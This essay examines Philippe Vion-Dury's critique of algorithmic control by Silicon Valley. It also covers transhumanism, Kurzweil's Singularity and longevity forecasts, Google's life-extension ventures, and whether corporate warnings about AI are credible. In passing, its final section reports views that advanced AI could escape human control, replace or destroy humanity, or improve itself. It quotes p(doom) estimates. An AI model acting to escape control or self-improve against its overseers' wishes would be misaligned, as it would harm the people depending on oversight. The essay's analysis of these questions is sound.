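# Philippe Vion-Dury on transhumanism, the Singularity and the AI ambitions of Silicon Valley

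## Who is Philippe Vion-Dury, and what does he say Silicon Valley wants?

Philippe Vion-Dury is a French journalist, born in 1990, who spent several years investigating Silicon Valley's technology companies. In *La nouvelle servitude volontaire* ("The New Voluntary Servitude"), Vion-Dury (2016) argued that these companies have a political project, which is to control individuals economically and socially.

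Every view credited to Vion-Dury here comes from a one-paragraph summary in the book's library record. The summary is about algorithmic prediction and doesn't cover transhumanism, the Singularity, Google's life-extension ventures, or AI risk. The arguments linking those subjects to Silicon Valley's politics come from other critics.

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. In Institut Diderot's *L'avenir du transhumanisme* (2020), the philosopher Olivier Rey describes it as a practical movement as well as an intellectual one, whose supporters try to steer public policy and research money towards the technologies they favour. The Singularity is a predicted point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Lacroix, in *Sauvegardez votre vie (pour l'éternité) !*, traces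 the idea from the novelist Vernor Vinge to the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil puts the date at 2045, according to the magazine profile *Google Ventures and the search for immortality* (2015). Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. AI risk here means the possibility that advanced AI escapes human control or causes a catastrophe. Vion-Dury's 2016 argument doesn't depend on any of these ideas, because it concerns software that was already in use.

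### From data to control

Algorithmic prediction uses data about people to estimate what they will do and to decide how to treat them. For example, a lender may have files on thousands of past borrowers. A program searches the files for traits that went along with default, such as a recent move or a gap in employment, and then scores each new applicant by how closely he or she resembles the people who defaulted. Below a certain score, the lender refuses the loan or charges more for it, so a person can be refused a loan because of how other borrowers behaved.

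Vion-Dury sees this procedure spreading through health, policing and security, hiring, insurance, and access to information and finance. He thinks it conflicts with principles that modern societies depend on, among them equality, privacy and the freedom to choose. The lender, for example, can offer different terms to two people who have managed their money identically, because one has a file that resembles those of people who managed theirs differently. Vion-Dury also lists creativity and diversity, presumably because a program trained on past choices will offer more of the same, such as job candidates who resemble the last ones hired.

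Companies that judge people can easily start to guide them. If a company can estimate what someone is about to do, it can intervene first with a recommendation, a reminder or a discount. According to a talk on Canal-U (2025), a French academic video platform, the business model drives the slide from prediction to incitement and then to control. A platform that earns money when people click or buy earns more if it can make its own forecasts come true.

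Vion-Dury foresees a world, designed mainly by Silicon Valley companies, in which algorithms assist, take charge of and constantly evaluate most aspects of life. In this world, nobody has to give orders because people adjust their behavior to what the software rewards.

They may also have trouble contesting algorithmic decisions. The American law professor Frank Pasquale made this the subject of *The Black Box Society*, whose title refers both to a recorder that logs everything, like the one in an aircraft, and to a device whose workings nobody can inspect. According to the review in La Vie des idées (2018), the way companies now make algorithmic decisions undermines privacy, fair competition and access to the information people need to defend themselves when a decision affects them. The reviewer considered the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook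 users' data, only a symptom of this deeper trend.

### An insurer that tracks its drivers

Insurance shows better than most fields where choice narrows. The following case is an illustration with invented figures, not one from the book.

Five drivers cost a car insurer, on average, €200, €400, €600, €800 and €1,000 a year in claims. The insurer can't tell them apart, so it charges each of them €600 and breaks even. Then it offers a tracking device. Drivers who install it pay their own expected cost, and those who refuse pay the average expected cost of all untracked drivers. Suppose each driver would pay €50 a year not to be watched.

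The two safest drivers accept at once. The €600 driver refuses, since the device would save nothing. But the three untracked drivers cost €800 on average, so the insurer raises their premium to €800, and the €600 driver gives in. The premium for the last two then rises to €900, and the €800 driver gives in as well, leaving only the most expensive driver untracked.

| Expected claims | Premium before | Premium after | Tracked? | Gain or loss, with €50 for being watched |
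|---|---|---|---|---|
| €200 | €600 | €200 | yes | +€350 |
| €400 | €600 | €400 | yes | +€150 |
| €600 | €600 | €600 | yes | −€50 |
| €800 | €600 | €800 | yes | −€250 |
| €1,000 | €600 | €1,000 | no | −€400 |

Economists call this unravelling. At every step a driver compared two prices and took the better deal, but the option all five started with, €600 and no device, has disappeared. The middle driver pays the same as before and now has a tracker in the car. The total claims haven't changed, but the drivers now split the cost differently. Together the five are €200 worse off, which is the value of the discomfort felt by the four who are tracked.

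Under the insurer's scheme, careful drivers no longer subsidise reckless ones, which many people would call fair, and if the device makes people brake earlier and crash less, its overall effect could be positive. But the freedom to refuse the device loses value with each person who accepts it. The score may also measure something other than careful driving. If the formula penalises driving at night, a nurse on night shifts has to either keep paying more or change her working life to suit the formula, which is a form of control without open coercion.

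### What the title takes from La Boétie

Étienne de La Boétie was a sixteenth-century French magistrate and a friend of Montaigne. As a very young man he wrote the *Discours de la servitude volontaire*, which asks how one tyrant, no stronger than anybody else, can dominate a whole people. He answered that the tyrant has only the power his subjects lend him, and would fall without a fight if they stopped going along with him.

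In *Vivre libre, quel projet dans la société algorithmique ?*, Ménissier (2021) draws from the text five reasons why people go along with a tyrant. They get used to being ruled. They lose the habit of criticism, more easily when they have no common place to talk. Amusements soften them, and they believe what the tyrant spreads about himself. Finally, a chain of petty tyrants beneath him profits from the arrangement and maintains it.

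Ménissier, who teaches political philosophy in Grenoble, thinks the diagnosis also applies to a society that runs on algorithms, where networks are designed to maximize both attention and comfort. He cites Vion-Dury's book and Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) as works that explicitly apply La Boétie's phrase to digital life. He also calls the idea unsettled, because scholars have only begun to describe digital power and the concept of freedom is itself changing.

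The five drivers fit one part of La Boétie's account surprisingly well. The two safest gain from the scheme, and their acceptance leads the others to accept it too, much as the tyrant's hangers-on keep the rest in line. La Boétie's remedy fits less well, because his subjects can see their tyrant and bring him down by refusing together. A driver who refuses alone just gets a larger bill, and the safest drivers have no reason to join in.

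In June 2016, Fourneret (2016) asked in *Existe-il une structure de servitude volontaire dans les technologies de l'information* whether critics of digital technology are justified in borrowing the phrase "voluntary servitude", if one goes back to the original. The article is not a review of Vion-Dury. A job applicant who never learns that a program scored the application has not consented to anything. "Voluntary" suits a person who knows roughly what an app collects and taps "accept" because it is easier, but it poorly describes a borrower who has no other lender. Vion-Dury speaks of *injonctions*, pressures on people to accept assistance and guidance, and urges his readers to resist while they still can. People can be under pressure and still accept freely, but the more their acceptance depends on pressure, the less apt Vion-Dury's title becomes.

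### Benefits, refusal and the power of prediction

The obvious objection is that people get something for their data. Ménissier, who is no enthusiast, grants that these technologies bring material and mental comfort perhaps without equal in history. Someone who shares their location to avoid a traffic jam may be making a sensible trade, and "servitude" is the wrong word for a trade they would make again knowing the full terms. The thesis therefore has to rest on cases where people don't know the terms or aren't in a position to refuse them. There are many such cases in credit, hiring and insurance, but film recommendations aren't among them.

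The law has also changed since 2016. The European Union's data protection regulation, in force since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with serious effects on them. This helps some rejected applicants but does less for the drivers, because the regulation makes exceptions for explicit consent and for decisions that a contract requires.

Doctorow (2023), in the French translation of a 2020 essay, doubts the widespread belief that machine learning and commercial surveillance let even a clumsy conspiracy theorist find vulnerable people and bypass their reason. If he is right, claims that news feeds remake people's minds need much better evidence than they usually get. This doubt matters less for insurers and lenders. A premium changes what people do without changing what they believe, and a refused loan affects the applicant whether or not the prediction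 behind it was accurate. Vion-Dury's argument is therefore stronger for algorithms that decide what people can have than for those that are supposed to shape their beliefs.

In *Technoféodalisme* (2020), the economist Cédric Durand objects that Zuboff's theory presupposes the free and autonomous individual of liberal thought. He sides with the philosopher Frédéric Lordon, who denies that society is just a gathering of such individuals. The objection also bears on Vion-Dury's thesis, since he counts the freedom to choose among the things at stake. Habit, schooling and advertising shaped people's choices long before smartphones. The thesis can survive this, but a critic can't simply lament the loss of an independence that people never fully had. The critic has to show that the new influence is worse than the old, for instance because private companies exert it and people can neither inspect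 it nor vote it out.

### What "political project" can mean

Vion-Dury makes his boldest claim in the subtitle, which describes an inquiry into "the political project of Silicon Valley". Read literally, "project" implies a shared intention, and the summary's wording suggests this meaning by stating that the Valley's leading players have a global political project. Lamy, writing in a journal of the campaign group Attac, makes a much stronger claim, that a group of oligarchs spent billions trying to impose a worldwide project of control.

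Showing that companies share an intention to control people would require evidence such as joint plans, or statements from several companies that control is their aim. Business practices alone don't show this, and public visions are weak evidence too. In CNRS Le Journal's *Silicon Valley, un sociologue au royaume de la tech*, the sociologist Olivier Alexandre says he learned to distrust the Valley's storytelling. He says about 90 per cent of projects there fail, in start-ups and big companies alike, and that stories help people manage this uncertainty and sell themselves. Critics, like investors, can make the mistake of taking these stories at face value and treating a founder's vision as a working plan.

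Perhaps, then, "project" means a common ideology. Smyrnaios describes beliefs that the Valley's elite share, and it would be odd if people who work, invest and socialise together had none. But ideology doesn't explain algorithmic control well, because the data collection continued while the leaders' politics changed. In 2016 most of the Valley's leaders backed the Democrats. In January 2025 several of the most famous were close to Donald Trump, whose administration made the investor David Sacks its "AI and Crypto Czar". The new alliance also has little shared doctrine. In La Grande Conversation's *L'avenir du technofascisme* (2026), the journalists Nastasia Hadjadji and Olivier Tesquet find that technologists and reactionaries are united by the enemies they name, not by common principles.

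The evidence is better for the remaining explanation, the business model. The Canal-U talk treats the Chinese companies Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi as the counterparts of Google, Amazon and Facebook, though they grew up under a government with very different politics. The insurer in the example needs no ideology and could be based far from Silicon Valley. The Internet's history also supports this explanation. Alexandre (2026), in *Les ruses de la raison numérique*, reviews Sébastien Broca's account of how the Internet came to contradict its own libertarian values within a few decades, and of the critics who attacked it. One of them, Kirkpatrick Sale, called for a Luddite revival in 1995 and smashed a computer to make the point. If control had been the plan from the start, those early libertarian ideals would be hard to explain. It seems more likely that many of the founders believed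 in them and later discovered what made money.

An effect can be political even if nobody designed it. Someone decides who gets a loan and on what terms, and the companies that profit have the means to protect the arrangement. Smyrnaios notes that in September 2021 the five American tech giants were among the six most valuable companies in the world, and that French governments talked of taming them but in practice accommodated and sometimes favoured them. On this evidence, Vion-Dury is right that the effects are political but overstates how deliberately they were planned.

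Silicon Valley's declared aims are easier to find on ageing and death. In *Google Ventures and the search for immortality*, Bill Maris, then head of Google's venture capital arm, said of the future Kurzweil predicts, "It will liberate us from our own limitations."

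## Why does he treat transhumanism as politics and religion?

It isn't clear that he does. His book may discuss transhumanism, but no article or interview in which he does so has been found. The political and religious readings come from other critics, most of them French. At least one also borrows from La Boétie. Bibard's *La tentation de la servitude volontaire* (2020) connects the transhumanist wish to augment human abilities with the temptation of voluntary servitude.

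Many of these critics have Kurzweil in mind, and his argument is more specific than words like "prophet" suggest.

### Thirty doublings

Kurzweil made the Singularity famous in 2005 with his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. Kurzweil thinks information technology in general improves exponentially like this, and that machine intelligence will too.

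Repeated doubling is hard to picture. Adding one to zero thirty times gives 30, while doubling one thirty times gives 1,073,741,824. After twenty doublings the total is about a million, only 0.1 per cent of the final figure, so anyone who projects a straight line from there will miss nearly all the growth. This is how Kurzweil can expect machines that are far less capable than people to overtake them within a few decades.

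But the result depends heavily on the doubling time. A quantity that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* years. Société chimique de France (2019) puts the growth of computing power at a billionfold in thirty years, which means it doubles every year. If it doubled every two years, the factor would be 32,768, and if it doubled every three years, 1,024. So more transistors per chip can't account for a billionfold increase. The rest has to come from faster circuits and from wiring more chips together, and more chips cost more.

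The doubling may also slow down. In a December 2016 lecture, Jacq (2023) pointed out that engineers were already struggling to remove heat from chips with 14-nanometre features. She expected quantum effects to make circuits unreliable at 7 nanometres, the width of a few dozen atoms. Manufacturers have since sold chips labelled 3 nanometres, although the label no longer measures any particular part of the chip. Her limit was therefore real, but engineers found more ways around it than she allowed for. On his blog, Olivier Ezratty adds economic limits in *Les stratégies industrielles de la singularité* (2024), since a further doubling may be physically possible but cost more than anyone will pay.

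### From faster machines to endless life

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whose work La Vie des idées (2013) reviewed, objects that even if hardware keeps doubling in speed, software doesn't speed up along with it. For example, a program might look for the best setting of a panel of on/off switches by trying every combination. Each extra switch doubles the work, so thirty doublings of speed, which make a computer about a billion times faster, let it handle only thirty more switches. In this case ability grows in equal steps, and Kurzweil's contrast between linear and exponential growth disappears.

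Systems that learn from examples have become far more capable because developers gave them more computing power, and this is the best evidence for Kurzweil's view. But it is a discovery about those systems that nobody could have deduced from the price of transistors.

Immortality is further off still. Kurzweil plans to stay alive until better medicine arrives, and *Silicon Valley’s quest to live forever* (Friend, 2017) describes how he divides the wait into "bridges". Bridge 1 is whatever slows ageing today. Bridge 2, which Kurzweil then placed fifteen years away, brings regenerated organs and cancer therapies tailored to the patient. He expects Bridge 3 in the 2030s, when robots the size of blood cells would repair the body from inside. In Bridge 4, which follows, robots would connect the brain to the cloud.

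The plan works only if medicine improves fast enough. According to Overland's *Google wants to live forever*, Kurzweil hoped that by the time he turned 80, medicine would be able to prolong life by one year every year. Suppose a woman can expect to live another 20 years, and each year medicine adds a fraction *r* of a year to the time she has left. She will then live another 20/(1 − *r*) years. If medicine adds three months a year, she has almost 27 years. If it adds six months, she has 40, and if it adds nine-tenths of a year, she has 200. If it adds a full year, her time never runs out, although she can still die in an accident.

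So modest medical progress helps her only a little, and nearly all the gain comes as *r* gets close to one. Cheaper computing may help researchers reach that point, but it can't shorten every step. To show that a drug gives 70-year-olds ten more years, they have to wait about ten years. They could measure an early sign of ageing instead, but they would first have to show that it predicts how long people live.

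Kurzweil's other route is to copy the mind onto a computer. He told his readers that, with regular back-ups, immortality becomes a matter of prudence. In *La mutation androïde de Google*, Kyrou (2009) calls the underlying belief a dogma. It holds that life consists in how matter is organised, not in the matter itself, and so comes down to information. Even someone who accepts this has a problem with the back-up. Suppose a man copies his mind on Monday and dies on Friday. The copy wakes up, remembers Monday and takes itself for him. But if he hadn't died, there would be two of them, and it is hard to see how the copy's long life would benefit the original.

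The copy may also have no experiences. The philosopher John Searle told Lacroix that no computer has ever played chess. In his view, it only turns zeros into ones and ones into zeros, and human observers interpret the result as a game. Plenty of philosophers disagree, and a computer's win at chess counts whether or not it understands the game. But Searle's doubt is serious for someone who hopes to go on living inside the machine, and faster hardware won't settle it.

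### What Google did

Google's connection with Kurzweil goes back at least to 2009, when it began funding Singularity University, a summer school near its headquarters that Kurzweil had founded with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. The investor Peter Thiel also funded the school. Google hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering in December 2012. In September 2013 it announced Calico, short for California Life Company, to work on ageing, and in January 2014 it bought DeepMind, a London company that wanted to build general-purpose AI.

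Calico has the clearest link to transhumanism. Friend reports that Bill Maris wanted a company that would "solve death" and discussed the idea with Kurzweil, who was enthusiastic. The Washington Post, in *Tech titans' latest project*, credits the founding to Google's chief executive, Larry Page, and describes Calico as a secretive research centre and the biggest bet on longevity so far. The German association Gen-ethisches Netzwerk lists three smaller investments in Google's venture portfolio: Foundation Medicine, which analyses the genomes of cancer patients, DNAnexus, which stores and analyses DNA sequences, and 23andMe, which sold individual genome tests for $99.

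In France, people took the aim at face value. The surgeon and entrepreneur Laurent Alexandre told Le Quotidien du médecin, in *Les nouveaux acteurs de la médecine vont tuer la mort*, that such companies openly want to break the last taboo, death, and will take over medical power on the way. Alexandre ran a genome-sequencing company, so he stood to gain if people believed that genomics would transform medicine. The Société chimique de France says Google aims to add twenty years to average human life by 2035, and adds that one could laugh at such a goal if it didn't come from the world's largest big-data organisation. But a company's size shows that it can pay for research, not that the research will work. All these accounts date from the 2010s and describe hopes rather than treatments, so they can't establish what Calico has achieved by 2026.

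The case for a single transhumanist strategy behind these three decisions is weak. Overland treats the hiring of Kurzweil as a sign that immortality had become something like a company mission, but Kurzweil's job at Google concerned machine learning and language, which matter a great deal to a search engine. Google also had ordinary commercial reasons to want DeepMind. Calico is harder to explain commercially, and its founding shows that Google's leaders took life extension seriously enough to spend heavily on it.

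### Who chooses

Critics who read transhumanism politically say that a few companies are choosing a future for everyone and presenting it as inevitable. The journalist Guillebaud (2017) would call transhumanism an ideology, and thinks entrepreneurs like Kurzweil have given it almost unlimited means. The reviewer of Lanier's work illustrates the imbalance with figures from 2013, when about two billion people were online in a digital world shaped by little more than a thousand scientists and engineers, most of them in Silicon Valley. In *Vers la déconstruction du transhumanisme*, the philosopher Herbrechter (2025) considers opposition to transhumanism perhaps more urgent than climate policy, because humanity may not last long enough to feel the full effects of climate change. This forecast of catastrophe needs as much evidence as any of Kurzweil's forecasts.

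Lacroix heard the talk of inevitability over dinner in San Francisco in 2014. He asked several people connected with Singularity University whether they would accept a computer port in the back of the neck. Christine Peterson, a nanotechnology specialist, said she would without hesitation. She added that resistance to new technology falls with each generation and that what he found hard to accept would seem obvious to his children. Daniel Kraft, who ran the university's medical programmes, described a form of medicine in which software constantly monitors each patient. He said people who avoid check-ups for fear of bad news would come to it for other reasons, such as drug doses calculated for their own bodies.

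Neither proposed to force anyone. But both assumed that people who refuse will eventually change their minds, and hardly allowed for the possibility that they have good reasons to refuse.

Kraft's answer also brings transhumanism closest to Vion-Dury's thesis on control, which covers algorithmic prediction in health. Apple announced its HealthKit platform in June 2014, and Google announced Google Fit two weeks later. Even if nobody in Silicon Valley cared about living forever, a patient who wants a personal dose would have to hand over the kind of continuous record that an insurer would also want.

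Transhumanists campaign for a future they claim is inevitable. If it were certain, the lobbying that Rey described for the Institut Diderot would be pointless. Their campaigning therefore supports their critics on one point, that this future depends on choices other people can contest.

### Transhumanists on the left

Rey's examples also show that transhumanism is more than a few rich companies. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and it became Humanity+ ten years later. Its members have their own politics, and some are on the left.

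In *Entre le désir d’améliorer l’homme et la peur de le perdre*, the French transhumanist Roux (2017) concedes that the modern movement began among libertarians in California around 1980, as the first personal computers appeared. He thinks the success of that first version blinds people to what came later. Roux defends technoprogressivism, the view that technical progress should go together with social progress, for example through fair access to new treatments. Critics who equate transhumanism with Silicon Valley overlook this current.

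Pièces et main d'œuvre, a Grenoble group that opposes industrial technology, published *Trois jours chez les transhumanistes*, a hostile report on a transhumanist conference held in Paris in November 2014. The report presents the main conflict of the age as one between humans and "inhumans" with a mechanical future. But the group's *Écologisme et transhumanisme* describes ecologists and vegans in the movement, and acknowledges that most transhumanists want to fight oppression and help the planet. These good intentions make little difference to the group, which objects to the technology itself.

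The technoprogressives weaken the claim that transhumanism is just the ideology of big companies, but they do less to answer the complaint about power. Even if an association publishes a manifesto in favour of equal access, Google decides what Calico works on. The alliance around Donald Trump that La Grande Conversation describes, whose declared enemies include democratic institutions and international law, is also very different from what Roux has in mind.

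Transhumanists' more general reply is that nobody has to take part. Their 1999 declaration claims a moral right to enhancement for those who want it. At Lacroix's dinner, the AI specialist Luke Muehlhauser compared implants to in vitro fertilisation. Journalists rushed to see whether the first test-tube baby was normal, and then the procedure became routine.

The comparison works for some technologies. If my neighbours have a child by IVF, I lose nothing, and I lose little if they live to 110. But once half the candidates for a job have an implant that improves memory, the others have to get one too or accept worse prospects, just as the middle driver in the insurance example ended up with a tracker that saved her nothing. *Le transhumanisme au service de l’idéologie du travail* (2023) calls transhumanism a new instrument of capitalist exploitation, a charge that is most plausible when workers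 compete with each other. A right to enhancement protects people who want it, but people who don't would also need protection, such as a rule that employers may not ask about enhancements.

### Prophets who give dates

The religious reading of transhumanism began with a sympathiser, the biologist Julian Huxley, who had been UNESCO's first director. In a 1951 lecture, he suggested "transhumanism" as a name for a new belief that the human species could transcend itself if it wished. He used the word again in a 1957 edition of his book *Religion without Revelation*.

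Writers who compare transhumanism to a religion today usually mean it as an accusation. The scientist and writer de Rosnay (2015) sees a quasi-religious myth in talk about AI, with echoes of the apocalypse and the last judgment, and finds hints of the sacred in Kurzweil's Singularity. Schovanec (2019) asks in *Posthumanism* whether the computer has become the site of a theophany, the appearance of a god. Gómez-Marín argues in *The false religion of transhumanism* that Silicon Valley is building a digital god, and that its creed is a death cult because it would sacrifice our species to a posthuman one. Pièces et main d'œuvre describe transhumanism in *Transhumanisme et cannibalisme* as both a substitute religion for technocrats and the ideology of the ruling class.

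Transhumanism does resemble religion, in that uploading offers salvation from the body and the Singularity puts an end to ordinary history. In Vinge's 1993 version, humans build one last machine, which then invents all the others and makes the big decisions. Kurzweil divides the universe's past into four epochs (physics and chemistry, life, brains, and technology) that lead to a fifth, in which technology merges with human intelligence. Lacroix calls this scheme providential, which is fair because a historian who chose other milestones could make the same past lead somewhere else.

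But a claim can have a religious form and still be true. Doctors who promised to free people from smallpox also promised a kind of deliverance, and they succeeded. In *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme*, the philosopher Hottois (2013) stresses that transhumanism is materialist and changes with science and its instruments. He also shows that people who share its spirit disagree about its ethical, social and political problems, so the movement hardly has a single creed.

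Kurzweil also gives dates for his forecasts. In The Observer's *Are the robots about to rise?* (2014), he expects computers to be smarter than people within fifteen years.

| Kurzweil's forecast | Due | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine can add a year of life every year | about 2028 | Overland |
| Computers are smarter than people | 2029 | The Observer |
| Regenerated organs, tailored cancer therapies | about 2032 | Friend |
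| Tiny robots repair the body from inside | 2030s | Friend |
| Humans merge with their technology | about 2045 | Lacroix |

The medical dates are hard to reconcile. Regenerated organs would presumably help medicine add a year of life per year, yet the table puts them four years after medicine reaches that rate. Either Kurzweil had other treatments in mind, or his timetable slipped between 2013, when he gave the first date, and 2017, when he gave the other. The forecast for 2029 looks much less eccentric than it did in 2014 because AI has improved so fast since then.

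Kurzweil's dated predictions count as science rather than prophecy only if he and his readers will treat a missed date as a failure. The American preacher William Miller also set a date, announcing the return of Christ for 1844, and when nothing happened some of his followers decided that the event had taken place in heaven. Kurzweil has personal reasons not to admit a failure. He was 66 when he spoke to The Observer, taking 150 pills a day in the hope of living until life-extending technologies arrive, and he will be 97 in 2045. He also sells dietary supplements to people with the same hope. None of this makes him wrong, but it is a reason to check his evidence carefully.

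Kurzweil tells those who find the hope itself unhealthy that accepting death in old age is no saner than accepting it in youth. He calls death "a great robber of meaning". A reader can agree with him about that and still doubt the timetable.

Some of his critics have been careless with dates too. CNRS Le Journal's *Transhumanisme* calls Kurzweil the "pope" of the Singularity and declares all the transhumanists' predictions false. It has a point about medicine, since fifty years of progress in understanding the brain had produced few new treatments. But a forecast for 2029 or 2045 can't be false before the year arrives. Neil Jacobstein of Singularity University reminded Lacroix that in 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years. By the end of the 1960s they looked like charlatans, but a computer did beat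 the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years later than they had predicted.

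## Does his critique weaken the case that advanced AI is dangerous?

Vion-Dury's critique weakens the case only slightly. It gives readers good reason to distrust what technology companies say about AI, including their warnings, but AI could still be dangerous even if the companies warning about it are untrustworthy. This is an inference from his argument, because no statement of his about AI risk has come to light, either from 2014 and 2015, when Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warned about it, or since.

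Someone can accept Vion-Dury's thesis and also believe that advanced AI is dangerous. His thesis is about who owns the algorithms and what the owners want, while the case for AI risk is about what a powerful system might do that its owners don't want.

### From Hawking to Altman

In 2014 Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat". BioEdge's *Brace yourself, humanity!* (2015) reports that Hawking told a London conference in 2015 that computers would overtake humans within the next hundred years, and that people would have to make sure the computers' goals were aligned with their own. The latest date in Hawking's forecast, 2115, is seventy years after Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045.

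Hawking had no AI company, but Musk helped to found OpenAI that December. *Recursive Power* (2023) traces Musk's warnings to longtermism, the view that the effects of present choices on the very distant future matter most. If superintelligence will determine that future, investing in AI can look like a duty. The paper uses Musk's funding of OpenAI as an example of longtermism in venture capital.

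Musk also signed the open letter of March 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That July he announced his own new AI company, xAI.

The best-known essays of 2025 contained more promises than warnings. In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the takeoff had started and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He wanted researchers to solve the alignment problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people actually have, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. In *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that superintelligence was in sight and that everyone should have their own, and he mentioned safety briefly.

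In September 2026, the warnings came from AI company employees. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) mentions workers at an AI company who posted gloomy messages about AI ending human life. One researcher quit Anthropic with a warning about self-improving AI.

### How a warning can serve a company

The philosopher Anne Alombert, a former member of France's national digital council, thinks the promises and the warnings belong to one mythology. In *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?* (February 2025), she called transhumanism the main ideology of Silicon Valley and said it serves the digital giants. She finds the same mythology in the 2023 letter, whose signatories feared "digital minds" that would threaten humanity's future.

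She rejects the idea of the machine as a double of man, which the philosopher Gilbert Simondon had criticised decades earlier. Georges Canguilhem, who supervised Simondon's thesis, added in 1980 that expressions such as "artificial brain" had begun as useful models in research and ended up in advertising, where they hid the people who make decisions behind an anonymous machine. A bank clerk who tells a customer that "the algorithm refused your loan" hides the decision-makers in much the same way.

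The linguist Emily Bender also objects to the vocabulary. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy coined it in a funding proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956, because he and his colleagues needed a label that would unite their varied problems and distinguish them from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. Today the label covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess or generate text, and Bender thinks this helps to sell them as one technology that can do everything. She has a point about the label, but its history is not evidence of whether a particular AI system is safe.

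*The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, traces the race for human-level AI to a family of ideologies that includes transhumanism, belief in the Singularity and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that people who expect AI to bring utopia share many assumptions with people who expect it to kill everyone. They still think a system meant to do everything is unsafe, because engineers can't test it properly without knowing what it is for, and they prefer systems with defined tasks.

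AI companies could profit from warnings about AI. Investors may reason that a product able to end the world must be worth a lot. A large company can also afford safety rules that would put a small rival out of business, and talk of extinction draws attention away from the products already on sale. *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (Prévost, 2026), a column for the French media-criticism site Arrêt sur images, treats a week of extinction stories that September as a media panic that delighted the industry.

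But warnings also put a company at risk, because they give governments a reason to ban its product. Tobacco companies denied for decades that cigarettes cause cancer, and they plainly thought denial was better for business. If self-interest explains a company's warnings, promises and reassurances equally well, we can't use it to tell which of them are true.

### What an interested warning is worth

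Alombert retells a story from Plato's *Phaedrus* in which the god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as a remedy for forgetting. Thamus answers that people who rely on written texts will stop exercising their memories and repeat things they don't understand. In Plato's text, he also remarks that an inventor is a poor judge of his own invention. This is a reason to be cautious about Theuth's claims, but only the point about memory concerns writing itself.

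Suppose that 20 of 100 technologies are dangerous, and that their makers warn the public about 18 of those 20. Because warnings are also good for business, makers warn about 48 of the 80 harmless technologies too. Of the 66 warnings, 18 are justified, or about 27 per cent. So a listener who put the chance that a technology is dangerous at 20 per cent should raise it to about 27 per cent after hearing its maker's warning.

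If a listener starts with probability *p* that the danger is real, and a speaker warns of it with probability *a* when it is real and *b* when it isn't, the listener's probability after a warning is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). The table compares three speakers for a listener who starts at 20%.

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
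|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns whatever the facts | 90% | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Company leader with something to gain | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Outsider with nothing to gain | 90% | 10% | 69% | 3% |

Even the worst speaker in the table leaves the listener's estimate of the danger at 20 per cent. A warning would be evidence of safety only if people warned more often about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones, and the critics haven't shown that they do. Warnings from ten company leaders are not independent, because the leaders compete for the same investors and read each other's essays.

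Real speakers fall somewhere between the rows. The researcher who quit Anthropic gave up a salary. Storchan's *L'IA est-elle en train de nous remplacer ?* (2026) presents Roman Yampolskiy, a security researcher at the University of Louisville who says people are creating something that can replace or even destroy them. He doesn't run an AI company, although alarm can bring an academic more readers. *Classement p(doom) des scientifiques*, a list of estimates of the chance of disaster from the French campaign group Pause IA, includes Lina Khan. She enforced antitrust law as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, so she had little reason to advertise for the technology giants.

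The same list includes machine-learning researchers' median estimates from 2023, which were between 5 and 10 per cent depending on the question's wording. In another study it cites, specialists put the risk of extinction from AI at 3 per cent and the risk of a catastrophe at 12 per cent. These are opinions, and an advocacy group chose which to list. A listener who starts at 5 per cent instead of 20 rises only to 7 per cent after a company leader's warning. People who start that far apart need evidence about the systems themselves.

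### What the systems do

The evidence on capability is strong. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, game-like environments without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

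Some sceptical claims now look too strong. Alombert writes that language models pick the most likely sequence of words based on past texts, and so eliminate anything original. She fears that writing will become more uniform as models train on other models' text. Much writing may become more uniform, but an average of old texts wouldn't get a player through an unfamiliar game. In HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, academics say that AI is still far from surpassing human intelligence and that generative models won't get it there. They could be right about intelligence as a whole, which includes much more than puzzles, but after those eight months the claim that AI is still far from surpassing it needs an argument.

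CNRS Le Journal acknowledged years ago that AI could beat people at particular tasks, such as go, but called the larger claims extravagant. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to dismiss as another special case because its rules differ from one environment to the next.

The computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia made a fuller case against the Singularity in *Le mythe de la Singularité* (2017). He argued that nothing guarantees Moore's law will continue, that a faster computer isn't therefore a more intelligent one, and that machines have no will of their own. The first two points have held up. Even if computing power doubles every year, it grows only about 1.6 times in eight months, so most of the jump on ARC-AGI-3 must have come from something other than faster chips, such as better training or more spending. Slower progress in chips therefore won't necessarily stop AI from improving, which makes the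 limits of Moore's law less reassuring than before.

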